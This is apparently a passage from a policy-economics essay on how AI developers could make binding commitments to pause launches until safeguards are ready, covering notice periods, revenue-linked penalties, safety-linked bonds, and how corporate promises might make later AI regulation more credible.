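| Arrangement | Earliest launch within the rules | What happens to the three-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 alone | Day 1 | The developer keeps it |
| 90 days' notice before weakening the policy | Day 90 | It disappears |
| Officer with a published override | Day 120, or day 60 with an override that needs 60 days' notice | It disappears or shrinks |
| Joint pause | Day 120 | The developer keeps it if the rival joins |
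| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Day 0, but not for capability research | The developer keeps it if the law binds the rival too |

Only the officer and the joint pause are meant to keep the model off until the safeguards are ready. The officer needs the notice period, because otherwise the company could rewrite the rules about the officer's job on the day he objected. A developer could put the officer and the notice period into the framework it files under SB 53 without asking its rivals or worrying about antitrust law. A joint pause is much harder to arrange, but it would reduce what a company loses by stopping instead of just penalizing it for refusing to stop.

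### Who would enforce a company's promise?

Companies have a large advantage over governments in making binding promises, because a parliament can repeal the law that restrains it, while a company can't repeal contract law or dismiss the judge. A company can therefore let outsiders enforce its promise by signing a contract, accepting conditions from a state attorney general, or making the promise in a form that SB 53 covers.

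Courts usually make companies pay damages for breaking a contract rather than force them to carry it out. Alaga and Schuett acknowledge that a developer could breach a pausing agreement and pay the damages, and they suggest tying the penalty to revenue. For a company with revenue of $60 billion, a 10% penalty would be $6 billion, more than the $5 billion in the example. American courts might refuse to enforce such a penalty in a private contract, but a legislature can impose one. EU competition law already allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide revenue.

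AI companies lack a group like government bondholders, who lose money as soon as a government breaks its promise of low inflation. A court can do little about a broken promise to pause if nobody with a reason to sue learns of it.

A developer could try to create such a group by borrowing on terms that depend on its safety promises. Companies already do this with climate targets. The Italian power company Enel missed a target for its 2023 emissions and had to pay an extra 0.25 percentage points of interest on roughly €10 billion of bonds, or about €25 million a year. That is tiny compared with $5 billion, but a developer could agree to a larger increase. More awkwardly, these lenders earn more when the company breaks its promises. They have a good reason to expose a breach but, unlike the owners of government bonds, no reason to prevent one.

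### Do company promises make later laws more credible?

Even if company promises are weak, they might help a government keep a promise to regulate. Acharya, Engle and Wang, in *Strategic Commitments to Decarbonize*, study this possibility for companies that pledge net-zero carbon emissions. In their model, firms first decide how much to invest in clean technology, and the government later sets a carbon tax. Each firm's investment also lowers other firms' emissions.

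A government that can't subsidize clean technology wants to promise a high carbon tax to encourage early investment. If each ton of carbon does damage of γ, and χ measures how strongly one firm's technology helps the others, the best tax to promise lies between γ and γ(1 + χ). With damage of $50 a ton and χ = 0.5, that is between $50 and $75. But once the firms have invested, the government would rather charge $50, because a higher tax now only reduces production. Firms that foresee this invest less, so the government faces the same problem as in the flood-plain example.

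Commitments by large firms make the government's promise more believable in two ways. Firms that have already cut their emissions lose less from a high tax, so the government is less tempted to lower it. The government also doesn't need to promise such a high tax, because those firms have invested anyway.

The same could happen with AI. Suppose a law requires strict safeguards, and enforcing it costs an unprepared developer 10 and a prepared one 2. The government abandons the law if the total cost to five developers exceeds 30. If none has prepared, the total is 50 and the government abandons the law. If three have prepared, the total is 26 (3 × 2 + 2 × 10) and the law stays in force. Safeguards also spread between companies, as clean technology does in the model. Amodei argues that competitors can adopt technical safety methods once somebody publishes them.

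But a commitment in this model is a public investment that a firm makes before other firms move. A developer that only promises to pause, without building safeguards, leaves the future law just as expensive to enforce. Acharya and colleagues also find that company commitments can replace missing subsidies but not a missing carbon tax. If the government can't tax carbon heavily enough, the commitments don't improve welfare and may reduce it. Voluntary restraint by AI developers could similarly do harm if legislators treated it as a reason not to regulate.

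Climate damage also adds up across firms, so every company that cuts its emissions helps a little, whatever the others do. In AI, one careless developer near the frontier could cause a catastrophe even if all the others were careful. Promises by four out of five developers may therefore do more good by making it easier for a government to regulate the fifth than by directly reducing the danger.
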